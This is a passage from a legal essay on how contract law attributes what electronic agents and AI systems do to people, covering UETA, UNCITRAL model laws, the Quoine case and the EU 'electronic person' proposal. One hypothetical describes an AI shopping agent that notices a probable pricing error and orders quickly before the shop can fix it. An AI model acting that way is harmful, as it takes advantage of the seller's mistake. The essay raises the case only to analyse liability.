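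Her second reason was that the amendments were biased toward sellers. Section 2-211(4) protected sellers from terms that buyers typed into a website, but buyers had no similar protection from terms they could not practically refuse, such as new conditions attached to a security update. Under section 2-213, a message could take effect even if nobody knew it had arrived, yet a seller could escape buyers' terms by building a website that ignored what buyers wrote.

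Braucher had represented AFFECT without pay, so she was not a neutral observer. The wording of section 2-211(4) is even-handed, because it would equally have protected a buyer whose software dealt with a human salesperson. But in 2003 most electronic agents belonged to shops and dealt with consumers, so her description of the practical effect seems right.

The drafters' side has conceded about half of this criticism. In *Salvaging Revised Uniform Commercial Code Article Two*, Gabriel (2020), the reporter, or principal drafter, from 1999 to 2003, calls the electronic provisions "hardly exceptional" for their time and "wholly unnecessary today", because UETA has essentially the same rules. This concession accepts the charge of redundancy but does not answer the complaints about "is formed" and the dropped terms, where the amendments went beyond UETA.

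Section 2-211(4) has a better defense than the one Gabriel gives. Without it, customers could type conditions into any blank field and later claim that the shop had agreed to them by shipping, even though no person or program there had considered them. The concern is fair, but ordinary contract law could probably have handled it, because a customer who knows that nobody will read a note already has a weak claim that the shop agreed to it.

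The electronic provisions did not gain business support either. Towle, a lawyer who had commented on the drafts for trade organisations for almost a decade, criticised the provisions in *Revised UCC Articles Erect New Hurdles for E-Commerce* (2003).

### Why the project died

Henning sat on the drafting committee from 1996, chaired its successor from 1999 to 2001, and was executive director of the National Conference when the amendments came out. In his account, the electronic agent plays no part in their failure.

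The committee began by rewriting nearly everything, including sections whose meaning it did not intend to change. Observers complained of "needless tinkering" and feared that courts would interpret the new wording as a change in meaning. The early drafts also regulated consumer contracts more heavily than the old article had. The work took years, during which *Hill v. Gateway* and an earlier decision about software made terms disclosed after payment the most contentious issue. Some participants wanted such terms to bind a buyer only if the buyer expressly agreed. Others thought it was enough that the buyer could return the product for a refund.

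In spring 1999 a five-person task force came close to a compromise. Three of the five sat on the committee, and the others were observers, one sympathetic to consumers and the other to industry. The American Law Institute approved a draft that May. By July the compromise had collapsed, and the commissioners were receiving many objections, mostly from industry. Opponents took out a full-page advertisement in *USA Today*. The leaders of the National Conference stopped the debate, and the two professors who had written the drafts resigned.

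The collapse of Article 2B left the new committee with another problem. The unclear boundary between goods and software had not mattered much while software licences were going to have their own article in the same code, with coordinated rules, because a product would get broadly similar treatment on either side. It became important once UCITA was a separate act with poor prospects in the legislatures. Consumer representatives and some business customers wanted as many products as possible under Article 2, where the rules were familiar, while technology companies wanted as many as possible outside it.

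The American Law Institute and the National Conference, which sponsored the amendments, disagreed about them publicly. The Institute approved a set in May 2001, and the Conference rejected it in August by 89 votes to 53, as Scott recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Article 2*. The final version excluded "information" from the definition of "goods" without defining "information". According to the official comment, a car is still goods even though it contains many computer programs, while an architect's plans on a disk are not. Courts would have to decide how far Article 2 applied to other mixtures of goods and information. Gabriel recalls that this approach pleased nobody except "the beleaguered reporter and chair of the drafting committee", and thinks the software question may have been the main reason the amendments failed.

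The vague definition of "goods" helped to sink the project. The vagueness was tolerable as long as similar rules applied whether or not something counted as goods, but became a serious problem when the rules differed. The uncertainty in the definition of "electronic agent" attracted much less attention, perhaps because few consumers then had software that could shop for them.

The National Association of Manufacturers campaigned against the finished amendments with a long list of objections. A committee of the California state bar reviewed the association's conclusions and disagreed with all of them. Henning thinks most of the objections were grumbling, and that only two issues, terms disclosed after payment and the treatment of software, led industry to spend money fighting the amendments. He also heard participants admit that a proposed rule matched existing case law but object to putting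 it in a statute because more buyers would then learn of their rights.

Henning's account mostly blames industry, which is unsurprising because Henning ran the committee. Industry opposition probably succeeded partly because few people supported the amendments. Braucher, who spoke for customers, thought that everyone affected preferred the old Article 2. The amendments would not have improved efficiency enough to justify the effort of learning new rules.

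### Three bills and a withdrawal

Legislators introduced the amendments in Nevada and Kansas in 2005 and in Oklahoma in 2006, and none of the bills left committee. In Oklahoma, a former president of the National Conference proposed a much shorter version, which satisfied none of the interest groups.

Nevada comes closest to a controlled comparison. The bill to amend Article 2 had two committee hearings, on March 31 and April 1, and went no further, according to the Nevada Legislature's record of *SB200* (2005). A companion bill introduced the same day revised other parts of the UCC and included rules for electronic documents of title, such as warehouse receipts. It passed the Senate 20–0 and the Assembly 42–0, according to the Nevada Legislature (2005), and the governor signed it. The same legislators were evidently willing to update commercial law for electronic dealings when the bill did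 not reopen the law of sales.

The sponsors withdrew the amendments in 2011. By then, Gabriel writes, the National Conference had "lost the will to move forward". The history of Article 2 in the Permanent Editorial Board for the Uniform Commercial Code's *Official Text of the Uniform Commercial Code* (2024) lists twelve sets of changes since 1962 but omits the withdrawn amendments. In 2022 the sponsors returned to part of the problem that had defeated them, with amendments on hybrid transactions, which combine goods with something else. The test under these amendments is whether the sale of goods predominates.

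The withdrawal did not change the law on electronic agents. Nearly every state has the definition that the sponsors gave up in 2011 in its UETA, so its failure in the sales amendments is not evidence against its wording. Nevada's UETA, for instance, covers sales of goods under Article 2 (Nevada Revised Statutes, *Scope*, 2014). An electronic agent can therefore buy or sell a camera there under the 1999 definition, and a buyer who types a return condition into the delivery box can still argue that the condition counts.

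## Attribution: deciding who is bound without defining an agent

Under UETA, machines can make a contract, but the definition of "electronic agent" does not determine which people the contract binds. Attribution does that by treating what a machine did as the act of a particular person. Suppose a factory's reordering system orders 10,000 brake pads when the factory needs 1,000. A rule of attribution would presumably treat the order as the act of the factory's owner. Contract law then determines the order's effect. The order is probably an offer, which the supplier accepts by shipping the pads, and the owner may be able to undo the deal because of the mistake.

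None of this requires a court to decide whether the system is an agent or how autonomous it is, but the court does need a suitable person to bind. There is little doubt that the factory owner is bound, because the owner chose the system's settings and receives the pads. When an AI shopping agent buys the wrong shoes, the candidates include the user who asked for shoes, the company that offers the agent and the developer of the model it runs on. A legislature could avoid choosing among them by making the machine itself liable, but the main American and United Nations texts all attribute its actions to a person.

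### E-SIGN and UETA pass the question on

E-SIGN protects a contract made by a machine only if the machine's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and Congress did not explain when that is so. Before a shop can use E-SIGN to hold a user to a shopping agent's purchase, it must show under some other law that the purchase was the user's act.

Section 9 of UETA makes an electronic record attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which is close to circular. The comment by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws is more useful, because it treats what a person's electronic agent does as that person's act. In its three examples, the record is attributable to the person whether they type their name on an emailed purchase order, an authorised employee types it for them, or their computer issues the order when stock falls to a set level.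 The drafters wanted to make sure that nobody would ascribe a record to a machine, "as opposed to the person operating or programing the machine".

In 1999 the people who operated a machine and the people who programmed it usually worked for the same business. With a shopping agent, the user is the operator (if typing a request counts as operating) and the developer is the programmer, and the comment gives no rule for choosing between them. The user is the better candidate, because the order carries the user's name and card number, and section 9 allows proof "in any manner", including passwords and other security procedures. But passwords mainly help to show whether an order came from the user's account or from a hacker, not whether the user should be responsible for an order that came from the account but that nobody wanted.

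Section 9 also leaves the effect of an attributed record to the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law. Under Section 10, if the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can also avoid its effect if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. The parties' contract and general law, including the law of mistake, govern all other errors.

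If a buyer who wants 10 reams of paper types 100 into a shop's website, section 10 may let her avoid the order, unless the shop showed her a confirmation screen. If she types 100 into her own shopping agent, she has made the error with her own program, not the shop's, so the rule for individuals does not clearly apply. If she types 10 and the agent orders 100, no individual has made an error. Under the comment, this is a "system error", governed by the law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a detection procedure.

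American law allows a contract to be undone for one side's mistake only under limited conditions. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the deal and seriously hurt the mistaken party, who must not have taken on the risk. It must also be unconscionable to enforce the contract, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. An order for 100 reams looks ordinary to a stationery shop, so the user would probably lose. An order for 100,000 might give a human clerk reason to suspect a mistake, but it's harder to say what a shop has reason to know when its software handles the order and no clerk reads it.

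### From "automated message system" to "automated system"

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has worked on the same problem for international trade, where differences between national laws matter more. Kern's *From Code to Consent* gives the example of a buyer whose AI system orders parts from a seller abroad. The order may be valid under the buyer's law, but private international law often lets a party rely on its own country's law to show that it never agreed to a contract. If the seller's law does not recognise declarations by autonomous systems, the seller can deny that it is bound.

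UNCITRAL first addressed attribution in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template for national legislation. The Model Law attributes a message to a person if it came from an information system "programmed by, or on behalf of," that person to operate automatically. This rule suits the reordering system but not the shopping agent, whose user did not program it and probably did not have it programmed. Other parts of the same article allow a recipient to rely on some messages that the supposed sender never authorised. UNCITRAL (2026), in a note by its secretariat, observes that legislatures have not widely enacted those parts, perhaps because they allocate risk and so intrude on substantive law. By contrast, Kern reports that 86 countries have enacted all or some of the Model Law.

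The 2005 Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts introduced the "automated message system". Its definition follows UETA's "electronic agent" closely but drops "independently", replaces "action by an individual" with "intervention by a natural person", and specifies that the person is absent "each time" the system acts or responds. The Convention upholds contracts that such systems make with each other or with people, and lets people correct some typing errors, but it has no attribution rule.

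The United Nations drafters changed the name deliberately. In 2001, an UNCITRAL working group regarded "electronic agent" as a convenient label but thought the comparison with a sales agent misleading. Agency law sometimes limits a principal's liability for an agent's faulty behaviour, and the group did not think those limits could apply to software. Kerr had complained that the American and Canadian drafters borrowed the word "agent" from agency law without its rules, and the United Nations drafters avoided this mismatch by dropping the word too.

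UNCITRAL was even stricter about terminology in its next model law. The *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) explains that the text avoids "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to imply that a system has an independent will. The text also leaves out "artificial intelligence", although the drafters meant to cover AI systems. The guide gives no separate reason for avoiding "agent", but the word would have fitted badly with its treatment of these systems as tools without a will or legal personality.

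UNCITRAL defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The word "necessary" is awkward, because "without the necessary review" could describe a system whose owner has neglected a duty to check it. According to the UNCITRAL guide, the drafters added the word so that human oversight alone would not exclude a system from the definition. The definition covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones.

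Of the six examples, only a purely mechanical vending machine clearly falls outside the definition of an automated system, since it is not a computer system. Whether the shopping agent that asks for approval falls within it depends on how its provider built it. If the user can turn the approval setting off, the program is capable of buying without review and is an automated system even while the setting is on. If the program cannot pay without a click, the purchase always needs human intervention. The search doesn't, but the guide limits "actions" to operations that a party may want to rely on in contracting, and a search hardly qualifies. The classification matters little here, because a user who clicks to buy has performed the crucial act in person.

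### The 2024 rules on attribution and unexpected output

Article 7 of the 2024 Model Law allows the parties to agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, for example in the rules of a trading platform that both have joined. If they have no such agreement, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A person cannot avoid attribution solely on the ground that the outcome was unexpected. The article leaves the legal consequences, including liability, to other law.

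The word "uses" replaces the older idea of a system that someone programs or operates. The drafters chose it because businesses now rent systems from third parties and have little control over how those systems work. A user needs some awareness of how the system operates and some control over its settings, but need not know about the particular action. Under the UNCITRAL guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, and could consider factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

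For a shopping agent, these factors can favour different parties. The user gets the shoes and sets the budget, while the provider deploys the system, controls almost everything else about it and may earn a commission. The user is surely the one bound to the shop, since the user wanted the shoes and the provider did not. The guide also preserves any claim the user may have against the provider. It would be harder to decide who is bound if the provider had programmed the agent to add a paid delivery subscription to every basket.

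Article 8 may then let the user avoid being bound by an unexpected action. It is in square brackets, which means that each country can decide whether to include it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the other party cannot rely on an attributed action if the party bound by it could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unexpected.

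If the factory in the brake pad example had ordered 1,000 a month for five years, the supplier should probably have noticed that 10,000 was odd, which satisfies the second condition. Whether the owner satisfies the first depends on what went wrong. A fault in rented software that had worked for years would be hard to foresee, but an owner who had typed 10,000 into the settings could hardly call the order unexpected. The article covers programming errors, transmission errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but still produce surprising results.

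| Text | Term for the machine | Whose act is it? | What if the machine's output was unexpected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) | Information system programmed to operate automatically | The person who programmed it or had it programmed | No rule on the system's own surprises |
| UETA (1999) | Electronic agent | The person whose act it was, including acts through an electronic agent | Mostly the law of mistake |
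| E-SIGN (2000) | Electronic agent | Left to other law | Left to other law |
| Convention on electronic communications (2005) | Automated message system | No rule | No rule, except for human typing errors |
| Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) | Automated system | Agreed procedure, otherwise the user | Optional rule based on what each side could expect |

The optional status of article 8 was a compromise. Some participants thought existing contract law could handle unexpected output and that a special rule might interfere with it. The rule also departs from UNCITRAL's usual principle that the same contract law should apply in any medium. For example, a buyer whose software orders too much could have a defence that would not be available if a careless clerk had placed the order.

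### Who has adopted the 2024 Model Law

The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the Model Law without a vote on 4 December 2024. According to UNCITRAL's *Highlights from 2025 NLA Activities* (2026), six countries enacted an UNCITRAL model law during 2025, but none enacted this one. The September 2026 overview table (UNCITRAL, 2026) has no column for it, so the table doesn't show whether any country has enacted it since.

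Mauritius had an opportunity to use the new text in May 2026, when its parliament passed the *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*. The act replaces the definition of "electronic agent" in Mauritian law with a definition of "automated message system", worded almost as in the 2005 Convention. It validates contracts made by these systems and adds the Convention's rule on typing errors, but it does not add the 2024 rules on attribution or unexpected output. The act takes effect on a date that the government has to fix by proclamation.

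The United Arab Emirates took a different approach in 2023, before the Model Law existed. According to Kern, its law on trading by modern technological means gives those means legal capacity but holds the business owner accountable for what they do. In deciding who pays, this has much the same effect as attributing the actions to the user.

Other bodies are trying to spread the 2024 rules without waiting for each legislature. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that the Commonwealth's model law is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. The European Law Institute, which expects legislation to take time, is working with UNCITRAL on model contract terms that businesses could use immediately. Such terms fit well with article 7, which gives an agreed procedure priority over the default rule.

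UNCITRAL's secretariat is also compiling its texts on electronic commerce into one. In its May 2026 note, UNCITRAL suggests that the attribution rule might also serve as a default outside contracts. The compiled text would also apply to trade-related services, which can include dealings with customs authorities. If a company's software files an incorrect customs declaration, the declaration might then count as the company's own act under a rule written for offers and acceptances.

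### Quoine v B2C2

Attribution settles whose act a trade was, but under the law of mistake the outcome often depends on what that person knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide that question for two sets of software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed. A separate Quoine program supplied the exchange with orders based on prices elsewhere.

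In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update all of its systems, so its program stopped placing new orders for Ether against Bitcoin. As the list of orders thinned out, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and it began to buy Ether automatically to close their positions. Boonen had set B2C2's program to use a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether when it could not find enough orders to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. The customers' accounts paid B2C2 roughly 3,092 Bitcoin for about 309 Ether, some 250 times their market value.

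No person chose these trades when they were made. Quoine noticed them the next day and reversed them, although its terms said completed orders were irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the trades were void or voidable for mistake, because the two customers would never have agreed to such a price and B2C2 must have known it.

In Singapore, this defence depends on what the party that was not mistaken knew. B2C2's program could not know anything, and Boonen learned of the trades only afterwards. The majority reasoned that his state of mind mattered because the program was deterministic and did only what he had designed it to do. The court could consider what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. It asked whether he had realised that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of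 that.

The majority found that he had not. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 if market data ran short, without foreseeing the failure at Quoine. The majority also thought that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. Quoine was therefore liable for reversing the trades, though the court rejected B2C2's claim for breach of trust.

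Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the United Kingdom Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it artificial to search a programmer's earlier thoughts for knowledge of trades that no one had yet imagined. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so the customers should have been able to undo the deal.

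The majority's test protects traders who rely on completed transactions, which matters on an exchange where one trade may finance the next. But it gives B2C2 a windfall that a human trading manually probably could not have kept. Mance's test removes the windfall but makes trades less final, because people will disagree about how wrong a price must be before a reasonable trader would notice.

Article 8 of the 2024 Model Law is closer to Mance's view. The customers could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price, and B2C2 arguably should have known this. Yet the article might not have changed the result. It applies "unless otherwise agreed", and B2C2 could have argued that Quoine's terms, which made completed orders irreversible, were an agreement about who bears the risk.

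### When no programmer chose the act

The majority's test works for Boonen's program because he picked the number. It is much less clear how the test would apply to a language model. The trial judge expressly left open the case of a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

Suppose a user asks an AI shopping agent for a good deal on a laptop and goes to bed. The agent finds a $2,000 laptop listed at $20, and its log contains the sentence "this is probably a pricing error, so I should order before the shop corrects it". It orders the laptop, and the shop's software accepts. Under the 2005 Convention and the Mauritian act, the listing would normally be only an invitation to make offers, but this does not help the shop because its software has already accepted the agent's offer.

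Almost any rule of attribution would treat the purchase as the user's act. The shop's difficulty is showing that someone knew of the mistake. No engineer at the developer thought about this laptop, and the user was asleep. A court that looks only for a programmer who foresaw a mistake would find none, so the user would keep the laptop. A human shopper who had the same thought before ordering would probably have to give it back. The test also favours developers who avoid thinking about how their programs might exploit errors, because a court will then find no guilty state of mind.

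Mance's question gives the clearer answer, because any reasonable shopper who was told of the sale would suspect a mistake. One could instead treat the user as the programmer, since the request is the last instruction the program receives, but wanting a good deal is different from wanting to exploit an error.

Article 8 should lead to a similar result, but the shop has to show that the user "could reasonably be expected to have known" that the price was unexpected. According to the UNCITRAL guide, this means what a reasonable person in the same situation ought to have known. The shop wins easily if the user's situation includes the contents of the log, but it may lose if the test is what someone who was asleep ought to have known. The drafters considered a separate rule letting courts infer state of mind from how someone designed a system and put it into operation. They dropped it because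 national requirements vary too much, and left the matter to judges.

### The user, the law of agency and the reasonable person

The simplest solution is to hold the user responsible for everything the machine does. According to Kern, the prevailing view in Germany is roughly that AI is the user's tool, that using it shows a general intention to make contracts, and that the user is bound by statements the other party would take for binding declarations. This protects the other party, who cannot inspect the software or know what the user told it. It also puts the risk on the user, who can set a spending limit or use a different program.

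The case for binding users to what their software does is stronger for businesses than for consumers. A factory owner can test a reordering system and insure against its errors, whereas someone who uses a free shopping agent can do little more than set a budget. Even in 1996, Allen and Widdison thought it too harsh to bind owners to every message their computers sent. The rule is easier to defend if users have some way to undo obvious errors and can recover losses from the provider when its design was at fault, but both protections depend on other law.

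A second approach borrows from agency law without treating the program as a legal agent. A purchase would bind the user if it fell within the authority the user had given the program, or the authority the user had led the shop to believe the program had. If the user asked for one pair of shoes and the program bought ten, the shop might have to take nine back, depending on what the user had led it to believe. Agency law also often treats what an agent knows as known to the principal. By analogy, the sentence in the log would count against the laptop buyer, which is a better result than the majority's test in *Quoine* gives.

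The analogy fails when the program exceeds its authority. A human agent who buys ten pairs without permission may have to compensate the shop, but a program has no money, so the loss falls on the shop, the user or the provider. Agency law does not determine which of them bears it. Noam Kolt, who doubts that agency law's usual remedies will work on AI agents, proposes new technical and legal infrastructure to make their activities visible and to allocate liability for them. The proposal is sensible, but it means that agency law identifies the issues and new rules have to resolve them.

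Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a third approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Much of the law depends on intention, which they think AI programs lack. They argue that courts should judge what the programs do by objective standards such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. A company should not be able to lower the standard it has to meet by replacing an employee with software. Their main examples are defamation and copyright, not contracts, but the idea also applies to mistake. The court would ask what a reasonable human buyer would have realised about a $20 laptop, not what the program "knew".

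This approach seems the most workable of the three when the defendant's state of mind is the obstacle. But it doesn't settle which of several companies is responsible, and it needs a standard for things that people cannot do. A program that compares prices at 500 shops in a second has information that no human buyer would have, and a trading program acts too fast to stop and question a trade as a reasonable trader would. Courts would have to decide whether to hold software to human standards or to those of other software, but they can do this without deciding whether a program is an agent.

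### Laws against blaming the machine

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on the airline's website said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. According to another page on the site, they could not. When the airline refused a refund, Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online.

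Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It did not need to define a chatbot or an agent to reach that decision. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns inaccurate information, not a contract that the chatbot made.

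California has since put a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A 2026 Kentucky proposal would also bar this defence. Article 10 of the 2024 Model Law has a related rule for contracting, under which a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking the law solely because it used an automated system.

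AB 316 does define which systems it covers. They are machine-based systems that vary in their level of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs. The exact boundary of this definition would rarely matter. It is debatable whether a trading program with fixed rules infers anything, but a defendant whose program fell outside the definition would gain only the right to argue that the program acted on its own, and few judges would accept that argument about a simple program.

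AB 316's limits matter more than its definition. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company that is barred from arguing that its shopping agent acted by itself can still argue that no one could have foreseen what the agent did. The two arguments will often rest on the same facts, and courts will have to decide how to separate them. The statute also does not rank developers, modifiers and users by responsibility. If a shopping agent causes harm, its provider and its user can each blame the other, and a court has to divide responsibility between them under ordinary rules.

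## "Electronic person": giving the machine a legal status

Rules of attribution work only if there is a suitable person to bind. In 2017 the European Parliament asked what should happen when a robot causes harm and no such person can be identified. It suggested, among other options, making the robot itself responsible as an "electronic person".

The suggestion to make machines "electronic persons" appears in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. Normally only the European Commission can propose EU legislation, so the Parliament asked it to draft a directive. The Commission could refuse but had to give reasons, as the European Parliament (2017) explained in a press release.

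The Parliament has published two different results for the vote. The press release gives 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451, 138 and 20. The resolution passed by more than three to one on either count, but the share of voters who abstained differs, from about one in seven in the press release to one in thirty in the summary.

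Electronic persons appear only in paragraph 59(f), the last of six options the Commission was to examine. It suggests that the law might eventually give robots, or at least the "most sophisticated" autonomous ones, a specific legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently. Paragraph 56 says that, for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The Parliament was therefore asking for a study of electronic persons, not a law creating them.

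### Autonomy and the "smart robot"

Recital AA defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out in the outside world "independently of external control or influence". No robot meets this definition literally, because its designers and surroundings both influence what it does. The recital partly reflects this, adding that the degree of autonomy depends on how sophisticated the robot's designers have made its interaction with its environment. Paragraph 3 also calls for human control over intelligent machines at all times, which a fully autonomous robot would make impossible. Autonomy must therefore be a matter of degree, but the resolution provides no scale or minimum.

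Paragraph 1 asks the Commission to define "smart autonomous robots" and lists five characteristics to consider:

- the robot acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and analyses the data;
- it learns from experience and interaction, which is an "optional criterion";
- it has "at least a minor physical support";
- it adapts its behaviour to its environment;
- it is not alive in the biological sense.

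The annex has a slightly different list. It drops the requirement that the robot not be alive, no longer calls learning optional, and mentions "the form of the robot's physical support" without setting a minimum. These inconsistencies may not have mattered much, since the Commission was supposed to write the definition. The physical support criterion matters more, because it makes sense only if the robot needs a body of its own, which rules out pure software. All software runs on some hardware, so if a server in a data centre counted, the criterion would exclude nothing.

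| Example | Body of its own? | Adapts to its environment? | Smart robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | Yes | No | No |
| Factory reordering system | No | Only by a fixed rule | No |
| Online shop | No | Hardly | No |
| Trading program | No | Yes | No |
| AI shopping agent, whether or not it asks | No | Yes | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the European Parliament's definition, a robot vacuum cleaner counts as a smart robot even if it never learns anything, because learning is optional, but a program that can empty its user's bank account doesn't count, because it has no body. Requiring a body is reasonable for some of the Parliament's purposes. The resolution also proposes a register of advanced robots and compulsory insurance like that for cars, and only machines with bodies can collide with people.

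The requirement of a physical body fits electronic persons badly, though. Recital AG states that the traditional rules do not work for machines that choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude contracts. A machine needs no body to do any of these things. Paragraph 59(f) would extend the status to robots that deal with third parties independently, but the programs that do most such dealing are not smart robots. The list also does not identify the "most sophisticated" robots, so a law based on paragraph 59(f) would have needed a second definition, which the Parliament did not supply.

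### The argument for a new legal person

According to recitals AB to AF, the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be considered simple tools of a manufacturer, owner or user. In this account, existing rules work when someone can trace the harm to a specific human who could have foreseen and avoided it, but they will not identify who should pay when a robot makes its own decisions. This leads to the question in recital AC of whether the law needs a new category for robots.

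The case for electronic persons has three premises: no human is legally responsible for the damage an autonomous machine causes, victims therefore go uncompensated, and the best remedy is to make the machine itself liable.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot that learns its routes from experience cuts a corner and knocks over a visitor, who breaks a hip. The manufacturer tested the robot properly, the hospital maintained it, and nobody told it to cut the corner. The visitor may lose a claim that requires proof of carelessness, which gives the first premise some support.

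But people can be liable without having been careless. Recital AD itself notes that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Under paragraph 54, strict liability requires proof only of the damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. The visitor can establish both without showing that anyone foresaw the accident. Autonomy creates a gap in fault-based rules, but recital AF treats it as a gap in liability law as a whole.

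In April 2018 more than 150 European experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics disputed the first premise in an open letter to the Commission. They thought the Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots and had a superficial understanding of unpredictability and self-learning. Part of this objection is weaker now that AI agents do many things nobody specified. The legal part holds up better, because a company can be responsible for a product whose exact behaviour it cannot predict, just as a zoo can be responsible for what its tiger does.

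The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reached a similar conclusion in 2019. It found that even when fully autonomous technology causes harm, the law can generally attribute the underlying risks to existing persons. Where it cannot, the group preferred imposing new duties on those persons over creating a new kind of legal person.

The second premise was partly true in 2017. The EU's product liability directive of 1985 already made producers liable without fault for defective products, but a producer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale or that nobody could have discovered it at the time. Both defences suit a robot that keeps learning in the hospital. The visitor might also struggle to prove what the defect was. The expert group accepted that victims faced such difficulties and recommended easier rules of proof, along with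 strict liability for operators of some risky technologies, especially in public spaces.

### What the status would add

The third premise is the weakest, because a robot has no money. Someone has to supply a fund or buy insurance before an electronic person can pay for anything, and the law could simply make whoever provides the money liable instead.

Suppose the delivery robot is an electronic person with a fund of €200,000, and the visitor's injuries cost €1.5 million. If the robot alone is liable, the visitor loses €1.3 million. If the hospital has to pay the rest, the robot's legal status achieves very little. The expert group argued similarly that personality would be useless without assets, and that giving the robot assets would in effect cap liability. The cap would also conflict with paragraph 52 of the resolution, under which a victim should not recover less because a non-human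 caused the harm, except in cases of property damage.

In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that legal personality is a flexible device and that a legislature could give it to a machine. But they worry that a business could assign its riskiest activities to a robot with few assets, so that any claims would be made against the robot instead of the business. Victims would then have rights against something that cannot pay and that punishment cannot deter.

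The other options in paragraph 59 would achieve most of what an electronic person was meant to achieve. They include compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a registration number through which anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund and contributors, and limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund. None of these requires the robot to be a legal person, so a legislature can decide separately whether to cap liability, a decision that is easier to overlook when the robot is called a person.

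### Companies, ships and trustees

The law has long recognised companies as legal persons, which gives defenders of legal status for robots a good answer to the complaint that only humans can qualify. The 2018 open letter argued that a robot could fit none of the available models, because as a natural person it would acquire human rights, including the right to dignity, and the company and trust models both require humans who direct the entity or ultimately answer for it.

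The objection about human rights is unconvincing, since legal persons do not all have the same rights. A company can own a building but cannot marry or vote, and a legislature could give a robot even fewer rights. The point that companies have people behind them is stronger. Seng and Tan make it too, and add that the same is true of ships, which the law sometimes treats as persons.

The ship is still the best example for defenders of electronic personhood. Someone with a maritime claim can often have a ship arrested in port without first tracking down an owner overseas. Treating the ship as the defendant gives the claimant something to seize. This works because the ship is valuable and can be in only one place. A delivery robot might be worth seizing, but a copy of a shopping agent is worth nothing to a creditor, and its operator can start another one in seconds.

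Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) considers a more demanding case, an AI serving as a trustee and managing property for someone else's benefit. One objection is that an AI trustee that mismanaged the property could not compensate the beneficiaries. Solum replied that it could be insured. Another objection is that it could not exercise judgment in situations its makers had not anticipated. Solum replied that the trust's terms could require a human to make difficult decisions. He did not propose legislation, and thought that no program of the time justified serious judicial inquiry into its personhood. His replies show that an AI trustee is legally possible, but they are a weaker argument for having one, since the same insurance could cover a human trustee who uses the same software.

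The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposed a compromise in *Digital Personhood?* (2018). Software would have just enough legal capacity to make binding declarations for its user, as a human representative does, and the user would be liable for its wrongs much as an employer is for an employee's. Teubner rejected full personality as unnecessary. His version avoids the problem of the empty fund because the user still pays. But the software's legal capacity is then hard to distinguish from a rule attributing its acts to the user, which American and UN drafters wrote without giving the software any status.

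Under a proposal by Emad Dahiyat, which Seng and Tan discuss, businesses that want to use artificial agents would set up companies for them, and the companies would have to disclose how the agents work and on what terms they contract. Seng and Tan reply that the need for such disclosures confirms the agents' limitations, because the agents cannot vouch for their own capacities or authority. They are right about present law, but that isn't a reason to reject the scheme. A company with human owners, money and an entry in a public register solves several of the problems that defeated the electronic person proposal, and Delaware's 2026 proposal uses a similar idea.

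### What the EU did instead

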